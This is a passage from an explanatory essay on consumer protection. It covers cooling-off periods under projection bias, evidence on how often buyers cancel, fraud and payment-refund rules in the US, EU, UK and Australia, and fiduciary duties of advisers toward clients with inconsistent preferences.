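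The later preference isn't always more reliable either. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, which Sovern cites, people were randomly given either a mug or a candy bar and could then swap. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, and 90% of those given a candy bar kept theirs. If owning the item had made no difference, about the same share of both groups would have ended up with a mug. Buying something can make a person want it more, which benefits the seller.

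### A purchase under projection bias

Projection bias is the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones. Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, modelled how a firm sets its price when customers have this bias. Customers are sometimes motivated to use the product and sometimes not, and the product arrives one period after they order it. They know how likely each mood is, but they misjudge how they will feel in the mood they are not in:

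predicted value in the other mood = α × value in the present mood + (1 − α) × true value in the other mood

At α = 0 the customer correctly predicts how much they will value the product later, and at α = 1 they assume they will value it exactly as they do now.

Suppose a craft kit is worth $100 to a motivated customer and $20 to an unmotivated one, and α is 0.5. The two moods are equally likely when the kit arrives, so it is worth $60 on average. A motivated customer knows they may lose interest, but expects the kit would then be worth $60 to them, when it would really be worth $20. They therefore value it at $80, the average of $100 and $60. An unmotivated customer makes the opposite mistake and values it at $40.

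A motivated customer buys the kit at $80. Half the time they gain $20, and half the time they lose $60, for an average loss of $20. If they can return the kit on arrival for $5 in postage, they keep it only when they are still motivated. Otherwise they lose $5 instead of $60, so on average they gain $7.50.

### How the firm responds

That calculation keeps the price at $80, but a firm may change its price when the law changes. Michel and Stenzel consider a monopolist that knows about its customers' bias. Suppose the kit costs $24 to make, returns cost nobody anything, and delay doesn't matter. Without any rule, the firm could sell to everyone at $40 and earn $16 per potential customer. It earns more, $28 per potential customer, by charging $80 and selling only to the motivated half.

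Now suppose the law imposes a waiting period, after which customers must confirm the order before the kit arrives. At $80, only the quarter of customers who are motivated both times will confirm, and the firm earns $14. At $40, everyone confirms and the firm earns $16, so it cuts the price, and customers pay $40 for something worth $60 on average.

If customers can return the kit for free, the firm earns the most by charging $100. Motivated customers order it because they can send it back, and the quarter who are motivated again when it arrives keep it. The firm earns $19. The customers who keep the kit pay exactly what it is worth to them, so they gain nothing.

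The ranking changes if the kit costs $30 to make. Under the waiting period, the firm then earns more by keeping the price at $80, even though only a quarter of customers confirm. Those customers still lose $20 on average.

| Rule | Price if the kit costs $24 to make | Average gain per potential customer | Price if the kit costs $30 to make | Average gain per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
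| None | $80 | −$10 | $80 | −$10 |
| Waiting period with confirmation | $40 | $20 | $80 | −$5 |
| Right to return | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Both rules can also be useless. If the firm would have sold to everyone at a low price anyway, a waiting period only delays the product. A right to return can lead such a firm to raise its price enough to offset what customers gain from that right.

Real cancellation rights differ from both rules in the model. Under American and European law, a buyer who does nothing keeps the purchase, but under the model's waiting period that buyer loses it. Real customers also often fail to return things they no longer want, while customers in the model always return them.

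### How often buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer cooling-off periods. Of the 200 that answered questions, 175 were home-improvement contractors and 25 were gyms. 155 of the 200 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Among these 155, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported cancellation rates of 10% or more.

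Use looks much higher in *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by the Australian state's consumer protection agency, Consumer Affairs Victoria. A telephone survey of 1,500 people, commissioned by the agency, found that about 8% of Victorians had used a cooling-off period in the previous two years, or nearly a fifth of those who had bought something the right covered. Initially 19% said they had used one, but the researchers excluded purchases and dates that the law didn't cover.

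Differences in what was measured and what was bought help reconcile the two results. Sovern asked what share of customers cancelled, while the Victorian survey counted people who had cancelled at least once in two years. Sovern's sample also consisted mostly of contractors, whereas half of the Victorians who cancelled had bought over the phone, 30% had bought from a door-to-door seller, and none had cancelled a building contract. Builders told the Victorian researchers that customers typically spend 12 to 15 weeks on quotes, soil tests and drawings before signing, and that a fifth to a quarter pull out during that time. Sovern's results may therefore be a poor guide to the quick, pressured sales that lawmakers had in mind.

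Customers also seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them about the right aloud. In Sovern's survey, 53% of sellers who relied on written notice alone said that customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The difference was statistically significant, but the sellers weren't assigned to either group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. One seller who didn't mention the right aloud explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

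A company in Victoria sold courses on building wealth for $3,000 to $6,000 at seminars, which the cooling-off law mostly did not cover. The one time it promoted a cooling-off period, about 70% of buyers asked for their money back.

### Why dissatisfied buyers keep what they bought

About a quarter of the Victorians who had bought something with a cooling-off period had second thoughts, including almost half of those who had bought over the phone. When the researchers asked dissatisfied buyers why they hadn't cancelled, 23% said the period was already over, 16% hadn't thought of it and 9% said it seemed too hard. Only 3% said they hadn't known about the right to cancel, although in the wider survey a third of buyers had been unaware of it when they bought.

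The interviews suggest other reasons. One mother regretted buying a $6,000 education programme within days, but she was embarrassed and afraid that the salesman would pressure her again. A man who bought holiday vouchers tried to cancel the next day, but the company told him to wait until the package arrived in the post. His sons later returned the vouchers to the company's office, but he got a refund only after the consumer agency stepped in. Another mother said the cooling-off period probably would not have helped her family, because they had bought a programme for their children in good faith and needed more than ten days to see whether it was useful.

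Paul Harrison, a marketing professor at Deakin University in Australia, ran an experiment on buyers' reluctance to cancel. The Consumer Action Law Centre (2016), a campaign group that commissioned the research, released the headline results in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*. Harrison reported that people who had a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Harrison attributed this to status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are even when changing them would be easy.

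In The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016), an industry representative said that sellers had largely given up high-pressure tactics and that complaints about door-to-door sales were very rare. But complaints are a poor measure here, because someone too embarrassed to cancel may also be too embarrassed to complain.

If inertia keeps buyers from cancelling, the law could make cancellation the default. Hoeppner (2012) proposed this in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, so that a doorstep contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it. The idea predates the research on status quo bias. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, drafted a model law under which consumers owed nothing for purchases made away from the seller's premises until they confirmed them in writing.

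Requiring buyers to agree to a purchase and then confirm it later would protect people with unstable preferences better than the present right to cancel does, because a buyer whose preference had reversed would not have to do anything to get out of the purchase. This is close to the waiting period in Michel and Stenzel's model. However, people who still wanted the product but forgot to confirm would lose it.

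### Whether rare use means failure

Sovern concluded that written notices alone give buyers only "illusory" protection. If few people cancel, most of those who regret a purchase still bear the loss, and lawmakers may wrongly think they have solved the problem. Sellers can also use the right to cancel in their own defense. When customers sued the lender First Alliance, the company told the media that a borrower had been given two chances to cancel.

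The right to cancel may also encourage purchases that people later regret, because buyers overestimate how likely they are to use it. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought customers were more willing to buy because they could cancel. A dating agency in Victoria said the cooling-off period "definitely helps them commit".

The opposing view is that cancellations are rare because the right to cancel has made sellers behave better. If sellers expect customers to cancel after a pressured sale, they have less reason to apply pressure. Something like this happened at a telecommunications company in Victoria. Its salespeople had been using the cooling-off period to persuade hesitant customers to sign, and 20% of customers cancelled. The cancellations cost the company money, so it told its staff to stop using this tactic, and the rate fell to 5%. But the tactic would not have been possible without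 the cooling-off period.

Early reports from American states are hard to interpret. A Maryland consumer association said it had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect in July 1970. In Michigan, which also had a cooling-off law, a state consumer council received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales, and only seven of those customers had tried to cancel within three days. Many sellers also offered cancellation before the federal rule required it. In a second study for the FTC in 1981, 81% of the 53 executives interviewed, all of whom knew their company's practices before the rule, said it had let customers cancel, usually for longer than three days.

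Sovern doubted that the right to cancel deters dishonest sellers, because buyers rarely use it, but cancellations would also be rare if the right did deter them. The Victorian survey is better evidence against full deterrence. Almost half of the people who bought over the phone had second thoughts, even though they had ten days to cancel and sellers knew it. Some of them were disappointed with the product and had not been pressured into buying it, but the overall result suggests that the right had not rid the market of dishonest selling. Dishonest sellers can also ignore the right, or move to seminars and other settings where it doesn't apply.

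Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that cooling-off periods have lasted because governments' advisers found new justifications for them, and that their effectiveness had little to do with it. Their low cost to businesses probably helped. In Sovern's survey, 83% of the businesses that answered the question said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little.

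Cancellation rates alone cannot settle the dispute, because they would be low under either view. A better test is to compare similar buyers with and without the right to cancel. The first of the 1981 FTC studies made this comparison for telephone sales, which only some states covered with a cooling-off law. In those states, 77% of buyers were very satisfied with their purchase, compared with 70% elsewhere. But the samples were small, and buyers in the states without a law were slightly more likely to believe they could cancel.

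## Fraud law and refunds for victims

A right to cancel is little use against a seller who has disappeared with the money. Fraud law covers these cases. It is meant to deter dishonest sellers, cancel the bargain and compensate the victim, but it can do one of these without doing the others.

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers* (2025) has examples of punishment, cancelled bargains and refunds. Courts sent three organisers of 8 Figure Dream Lifestyle, a marketing scheme aimed partly at retirees, to prison for 22 to 36 months. Prison may deter others, but it doesn't return anyone's money. Aqua Finance lent money for water filters that its dealers sold door to door, and the FTC alleged that the dealers had deceived customers about the loans. The company settled by forgiving $23.6 million of debt, which cancelled part of the bargain, and paying $20 million in refunds. Restoro, a company in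 Cyprus, allegedly used fake warnings to frighten people into paying for computer repairs. It paid $26 million, from which the FTC sent 736,375 payments averaging about $35.

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that one section of the FTC Act did not authorise courts to order refunds, which made it harder for the FTC to compensate victims. The agency now works with state attorneys general or relies on another section. In its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), it told Congress that the threat of a civil suit does not always deter people willing to commit crimes, and that suing them abroad is difficult and expensive. It therefore prioritises action against companies within its reach that help foreign scammers. Paddle, a British firm with an American subsidiary, paid $5 million to settle allegations that it had processed Restoro's card payments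 without proper safeguards.

### How careful buyers have to be

Whether a seller has broken deception law usually depends on how an imagined buyer would react. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their choice. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or terminally ill people, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would react.

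American law was once more protective. In 1944 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against the maker of a "Rejuvenescence" face cream, reasoning that the law also protected "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". By 1963 the FTC had limited this protection, observing that an American bakery can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark.

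The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses as its standard the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them vulnerable, and the trader could have foreseen this, the standard is the average member of that group.

In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even an average consumer's decisions may be impaired by cognitive biases. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered loans together with unrelated insurance. The court did not find the combined offer automatically unfair, but its reasoning could support protecting people whose choices are inconsistent as well as people who believe something false.

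These standards determine how much care buyers must take. Buyers bear the loss if they fall for a claim that would mislead hardly any reasonable person. If the claim would mislead reasonable people, the seller is liable, and even a careless buyer may share in the refund.

### Following a stolen $5,000

Payment law has its own standards of care. Suppose a thief gets a customer's password and transfers $5,000 out of their American bank account. If the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, they lose at most $50. After that, the limit is $500. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of it appearing on a statement, they can also lose whatever the thief takes from then on.

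Carelessness doesn't raise the limits on a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, even if the customer wrote a PIN on the card. If the bank thinks the customer authorised a transfer, the bank has to prove it. For credit cards, the most a customer can lose from unauthorised use is $50.

Suppose the thief instead phones, pretends to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades the customer to send the $5,000. American law treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the customer initiated it without permission. Because the customer initiated this one, they generally have no federal right to a refund, though some banks pay voluntarily. This rule is harder to apply when an AI agent makes the payment.

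| What happened | Most the customer can lose | Who covers the rest |
|---|---|---|
| US: a thief spends $5,000 on a stolen credit card | $50 | The card issuer or the shop |
| US: a thief transfers $5,000 and the customer reports it within two business days | $50 | The bank |
| US: a thief tricks the customer into transferring $5,000 | $5,000 | Nobody, unless a bank volunteers |
| UK: a thief tricks the customer into transferring £5,000, and the claim is eligible | £100 | The sending and receiving firms, half each |

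Credit card users have more protection for payments they make themselves, because they can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. In the FTC's 2025 fraud reports, credit cards were the most common payment method, but people lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Weaker protection may be one reason. Another is that people are more likely to use bank transfers for large sums.

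European customers also have strong rights when someone else makes the payment, but gross negligence can count against them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises the case of a Polish woman selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. Her bank refused to refund her, saying she had been grossly negligent.

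The court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities. The bank can later reclaim the money, but it must prove gross negligence. Who holds the money during a dispute matters most for small sums, because the other side must decide whether €700, for example, is worth a lawsuit.

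### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the main rule, commissioned a review of its first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). A claim works as follows:

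1. The customer reports the scam to the firm that sent the payment, within 13 months.
2. The sending firm usually refunds the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It may deduct up to £100.
3. The firm that received the stolen money pays the sending firm half of the refund.

On a loss of £5,000, a sending firm that deducts the full £100 refunds £4,900 and collects £2,450 from the receiving firm.

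Customers have to pay attention to relevant warnings, report scams promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to a police report if necessary. A firm can reject a claim if the customer was grossly negligent about these duties. But it cannot reject the claim or deduct the £100 if a vulnerability such as illness seriously affected the customer's ability to protect themselves from the scam.

According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The lower limit affects few people, since more than 99% of reimbursable claims are for less than £85,000. The rule's exclusions, which matter more, are international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes about the quality of goods.

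According to PSR figures updated in July 2026, customers had made about 438,300 claims by March 2026, of which about 301,500 qualified. Firms had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

Frontier Economics calculated a lower refund rate of 65%, up from 54% before the rule. Its figure includes many losses that the rule excludes, so it is a better guide to what victims as a group still lose, which is 35% of the money stolen.

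A victim's chance of a refund still depends on their bank. Payment Expert (2026) reported that before the rule, refund rates among Britain's 14 largest banking groups differed by as much as 61 percentage points. In Frontier's data for 2025, rates ranged from 21% to 94%. Part of the difference comes from record-keeping and how many customers fell for cryptocurrency scams. But firms also judge customers differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none for that reason. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable.

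### What firms did once they had to pay

Many large banks were already refunding tricked customers under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, not counting one bank with its own refund guarantee. Firms generally paid nothing when stolen money arrived in an account they had opened for a criminal, but the new rule made them liable for half of each refund.

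Firms responded by monitoring outgoing and incoming payments more closely. Many introduced more targeted warnings, and some moved from simple limits on payment size to checks tailored to the type of scam and the customer's risk. Specialist staff phoned customers to talk them out of suspicious payments, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". Firms also checked incoming payments for signs of mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. One firm outside the voluntary code said that the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm introduced machine-learning models and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

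The value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the rule cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most, and some not at all. Frontier Economics took this difference as evidence that the rule was a key cause of the fall, because the rule gave the worst firms the strongest reason to improve.

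This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period often move closer to the average in the next, regardless of the law. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms' stated reasons for investing strengthen the case, but the figures don't yet show what happened to investment scams, which victims can take an average of 18 months to report.

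Total refunds did not rise. Fraud fell by £73 million, of which firms would have refunded about £39 million at the old rate of 54%. They now refund about £39 million more of the remaining fraud, so the two changes cancel out. Firms also spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

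Some of that benefit may have come at the expense of other victims. Losses to international APP scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell at the same rate as reported ones, the rule's net effect was between a cost of £4 million and a benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thought the rule had probably done more good than harm, because fraud would likely have grown without it.

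A refund therefore moves the loss from the victim to a firm that sees millions of payments and can build systems to detect fraud. The customer may be as easy to deceive as before, but the bank now has a reason to step in. Frontier found no evidence that customers had become less careful, though only 24% of consumers knew about the policy.

Payment firms now face some of the pressure that the losses used to put on victims. At most firms, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. If firms recover these costs by raising prices for everyone, the rule works like the even levy in the earlier model, and careful customers help pay for other people's losses.

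### Rules in the EU and Australia

Social media companies and phone networks carry many of the messages that start scams, but they pay nothing under the British rule. Under the EU's reform of its payment rules, a platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after learning of it would be liable to the payment firms that refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Payment firms that receive suspicious transfers would have to freeze them.

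The reform's refund right for tricked customers is narrower than Britain's. It applies when a scammer pretends to work for the customer's payment firm. If the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the firm, the firm must refund the full amount. Someone who sends money to a fake investment adviser would not qualify under this provision.

The EU's member states approved the reform by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, The Portugal Brief reports in *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the law enters into force, according to the software company Finologee, so banks are unlikely to have to follow them before late 2028.

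Australia's parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law lets the government require whole industries, starting with banks, telecommunications companies and some digital platforms, to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Victims do not get an automatic refund, but they can claim compensation if a firm failed in its duties. More than one firm may have to contribute.

The British rule gives banks a reason to stop any scams they would have to refund, including scams that get past every required check. An Australian bank that has done everything the law requires owes nothing, and the victim bears the loss. But Australian law also covers companies that may be able to stop a scam before the victim contacts a bank.

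In June 2026, a US House committee advanced bills that would give banks more flexibility to fight payments fraud (PYMNTS, *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills*, 2026).

### How much Americans lose

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from over $12 billion in 2024. About half of the 2025 total went to investment scams. The true losses are larger because most victims never report them to the authorities.

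The FTC estimated that fraud losses in 2024 totaled between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. It relied on a study that compared customer records from nine fraud cases with the complaints authorities had received. In cases where the average loss was below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

In 2024 people reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones. The high estimate assumes that these were 2% of the smaller losses and 6.7% of the larger ones, which puts the actual totals at about $8 billion and $188 billion. But losses of $10,000 or more made up 93% of the money reported, and none of the nine cases had an average loss that large. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, which is also unrealistic.

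The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, used FBI data to estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, more than seven times the reported amount (*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026).

Public enforcement recovers a small part of these losses. The FTC told Congress that it had obtained over $1.8 billion in redress in its 2025 fiscal year. Its report on older consumers put relief at more than $311 million for the same year, possibly because it counted only money that had reached consumers. Even the larger sum is about 11% of the losses reported for 2025 and about 6% of the low estimate for 2024.

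Banks can save more of the money in individual cases when they act fast. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to freeze transfers in 2,651 incidents, and the banks stopped $469 million of the $651.5 million that victims had reported losing. None of these figures includes ordinary refunds from banks and card companies, so they do not show the overall refund rate for the United States.

### False beliefs and contradictory preferences

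Most fraud works by making people believe something false. Some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in the name of a bank, according to a 2026 FTC announcement. The scammers then persuade people to move their money to "protect" it. A person with coherent preferences who believed the alert would also move the money. The loss might teach them to distrust such alerts, but it would not show that their preferences conflict.

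Refunds for this kind of fraud remove little of the pressure toward coherence, because most of the losses had another cause. Fraud law also does little for people with circular preferences who know all the facts. Gustafsson's dean doesn't lie to the job candidate, and each $20 goes to the person the candidate meant to pay, for the swap the candidate wanted, so the payments would not count as a scam under the British rule.

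Some scams exploit both weaknesses. Older people told FTC staff that callers posing as government agents threatened them with legal action, and that they paid before they had time to think or consult their families. The threat was false, and the rush kept them from acting on the preference they would have had an hour later.

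## Fiduciary duties and decisions made by others

Refunds and cancellation rights help people undo bad choices. People can also hand a choice to a trustee, lawyer or financial adviser, who often owes them a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in their interest.

The duty of loyalty forbids fiduciaries to put their own interests ahead of the client's. A trustee may not, for example, buy the trust's house at a bargain price or take a secret payment from a fund manager. The duty of care requires fiduciaries to act with the diligence and skill of a prudent person. A trustee who honestly puts all of a trust's money into one company without looking at its accounts meets the duty of loyalty but not the duty of care.

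Trustees and lawyers owe both duties, but only some financial advisers do. In the United States, registered investment advisers are fiduciaries. Brokers have traditionally only had to recommend suitable investments, and many people work as both.

A fiduciary who breaches the duty usually has to make up the client's loss. A disloyal one may also have to hand over any profit, even if the client lost nothing. Courts can remove trustees, and lawyers can lose their fees or their licence.

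### How delegation replaces consistency

Gustafsson's job candidate, who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, could send a lawyer to negotiate with the dean. A lawyer who sticks to one ranking of the contracts has to override at least one of the candidate's preferences, and with three of the possible rankings the lawyer overrides only one.

| Lawyer's ranking, best first | Preference it overrides | Swaps the lawyer accepts | Fees |
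|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | None | $0 |
| C, A, B | B over C | A for C | $20 |
| B, C, A | A over B | A for C, then C for B | $40 |

The trades stop in every case, whereas the candidate alone would pay $60 a round for as long as the dean kept offering. The candidate's preferences are still circular, but the dean now has to trade with someone whose preferences aren't.

The lawyer still has to decide which preference to override, and the candidate's choices don't favour any of the three rankings. The lawyer can ask which preference is strongest, or which one the candidate would give up after thinking it over, but an inconsistent client may answer differently next week.

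Preferences that change over time are a little easier to interpret. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) follows a common practice among economists by disregarding the extra weight that people give to the present. People also disregard it when they plan for next month, so an adviser who holds them to the plan is following a preference they once held. But the adviser is assuming that the earlier preference is the right one to follow, and a client who suddenly wants to withdraw their savings may have a good reason.

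An outsider may also predict a person's lapses better than the person can. Laibson cites an online experiment by Fedyk in which participants gave later rewards about 82% of the weight they gave immediate ones. They guessed 87% for other participants and 103% for themselves. The guess for themselves was not statistically different from 100%, which would mean no bias.

Delegation protects clients less if they can overrule the person they appointed. A trustee controls the trust's property, and the beneficiary usually can't order a sale. A broker's client can, so the client's changes of mind can still cost them money.

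The law can also limit how far fiduciaries may consider clients' wishes. In November 2026 the US Labor Department proposed new investment duties for the people who run workplace retirement plans. Almazora (2026) reports in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* that the proposal would end a provision on participants' preferences, and that officials expect it to make environmental, social and governance funds a rare choice.

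### One client and two advisers

Suppose a client wants to move $200,000 from a former employer's retirement plan into an annuity, an insurance contract that can provide an income in retirement. Two annuities hold the same investments, which earn 5% a year before costs. The first charges 2.5% a year and pays the seller a 7% commission. The second charges 1% a year and pays the seller a 1% commission.

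An adviser paid by commission earns $14,000 for selling the first annuity and $2,000 for selling the second. If the adviser sells the first, the client has about $256,000 after ten years. An adviser under a fiduciary duty charges the client $3,000, takes no commission and recommends the second annuity, which leaves the client with about $292,000 after ten years.

The gap can widen if the client's preferences are unstable. Suppose the client wants growth after share prices rise and safety after they fall. The first adviser can sell a new annuity after each change and collect another commission, much as the dean charges for each swap. The fiduciary has to ask whether the client's needs have changed. A fee for every consultation would also reward needless switching, so changing how advisers are paid doesn't solve the problem without the duty.

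The duty deters bad advice only if clients can enforce it. Compensating the client for the difference between the two annuities would cost the first adviser about $40,000. Selling the worse annuity earns the adviser an extra $12,000, so it is still profitable if the chance of having to compensate the client is below 30%.

The conflict of interest in this example is realistic. Variable annuities are annuities whose value depends on investments. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang report that American insurers pay brokers commissions on them ranging from nothing to more than 10% of what the customer pays in. Brokers earn more for selling annuities with higher expenses and more complaints. Sales were roughly four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

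### Whether the duty improves advice

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) studies annuity sales in American states that differ on whether brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty. Such a duty can change the advice people get in two ways. It can raise firms' fixed costs, such as spending on compliance staff, which keeps some firms out of the market whether their advice is good or bad. It can also raise the cost of giving bad advice, which gives the remaining firms a reason to recommend better products.

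The distinction matters because fixed costs might drive out good advisers. The researchers found both effects. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. But better average advice doesn't help a client whose adviser has left the market and who can't find another.

Evidence on outright misconduct is less encouraging. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers about 1.2 million American advisers, most of them brokers, from 2005 to 2015. It counts six of the 23 kinds of entry on an adviser's public record as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement and final rulings by regulators. About 0.6% of advisers had a new misconduct entry in a given year, and 7.3% had at least one in their career. The median settlement was $40,000 and the mean about $550,000.

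Among registered advisers with a record of misconduct, 27% had more than one entry, compared with about 2% expected by chance alone. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Almost half of the advisers who committed misconduct had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, typically at a firm that paid less and employed more people with similar records. Firms had little financial reason to be stricter. By the researchers' rough estimate, dismissing an offender saved a firm $55,000 in expected settlements the next year, while advisers who kept their jobs brought in $52,000 more revenue than those dismissed.

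Investment advisers, who already owed a fiduciary duty, showed similar patterns. About 12% of people registered only as investment advisers had an entry of any kind on their record, compared with 11% of those registered only as brokers and 22% of those registered as both. Egan and colleagues concluded that fiduciary standards may not be a simple way to reduce misconduct.

These figures don't show that the duty has no effect. The groups serve different clients, and a stricter standard can make more kinds of conduct a breach. The annuity study also measured a different outcome. A duty could improve what advisers recommend without reducing the number caught breaking the rules, because a broker can lawfully sell an expensive annuity that never leads to a complaint.

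### The American rule on retirement advice

The adviser in the example would probably not be a fiduciary under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace retirement plans. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) describes the 1975 test for who counts as one. The adviser must give investment advice regularly, under a mutual agreement that it will be the primary basis for investment decisions, and the advice must reflect the needs of the plan. Advice to move savings out of a plan is often a one-time recommendation, so it usually fails the test, even though the move may be the largest financial decision the client ever makes.

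The Labor Department has tried to widen the definition since 2010. It withdrew its first proposal, and a federal appeals court overturned a second version in 2018. A third, adopted in 2024, would have covered advice on moving savings out of a plan, but two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July. The courts struck it down on 12 and 17 March 2026, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026).

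The US Department of Labor (2026) restored the 1975 test the next day. It announced that it had no current plans for a new rule and argued that the 2024 version had wrongly made brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries even when they had no relationship of trust and confidence with the customer. The restored test therefore still applies in late 2026. The November proposal on plan investments concerns people who are already fiduciaries.

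Customers still have some protection from a 2019 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, which requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest, and from state standards. The industry considers these protections sufficient. But Tim Hauser, a former senior Labor Department official, told Bloomberg Government that insurance agents should not be able to present themselves as investment professionals without accepting ERISA's obligations. Similar disputes could arise over firms that provide AI agents.

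### Self-control supplied by employers

People can also delegate without appointing a fiduciary. An employee with weekly deadlines has less freedom to procrastinate, and a worker whose employer pays into a pension can't spend that money now. Laibson calls this private paternalism, meaning that a private institution advances people's interests by restricting their freedom.

People seldom buy such restrictions for their own sake. Laibson found only a few products that offer pure commitment, such as software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Participants in experiments often accept limits on their future choices but are rarely willing to pay for them. Employers and colleges impose many limits but hardly ever mention them in their advertising.

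His explanation starts with a person who doesn't foresee their own lack of self-control. Effort of e causes e²/2 of discomfort now and brings a reward of e later. The person plans to choose e = 1, for a net gain of 0.5. When the time comes, they give the later reward half weight, so they choose e = 0.5 and gain only 0.375.

An employer can exploit this. Suppose the worker could get 0.5 elsewhere, the highest possible effort is 1, and the only employer offers a wage of 1 for effort of 1 or a wage of 0.25 for effort of 0.5. The worker expects to choose the harder option and gain 0.5. Once on the job, they find the two options equally unappealing, so the employer can get them to choose the easier one by raising its wage by a trivial amount. The worker then gains about 0.125. If employers compete, they bid up the wage for the easier option to 0.5, and the worker gains 0.375, still less than the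 0.5 available elsewhere.

The outcome changes if workers choose employers by asking how satisfied the current staff are. A firm that requires effort of 1 and pays 1 gives its workers a gain of 0.5, so it attracts people from firms where they gain 0.375. Workers don't have to understand their own weakness or know why the firm's staff are better off. But changing jobs has to be difficult enough that they can't leave for an easier one as soon as the work becomes unpleasant.

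Laibson thought the exploitative version described most jobs poorly, because workers complain about working too hard, not about slacking off. He thought it described credit cards, health clubs and holiday time-shares better.

Retirement saving is a harder case. Partly for tax reasons, employers do provide pensions that many workers would not arrange for themselves. But ratings by current staff can't show how well a pension will support them in 30 years, so firms have little to gain by making it a good one. Laibson therefore saw a case for public measures such as tax incentives and compulsory saving through Social Security, the American state pension. Ratings also fail when employers pressure staff to write good reviews. And nobody supervises what people do at home.

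### When advisers share their clients' mistakes

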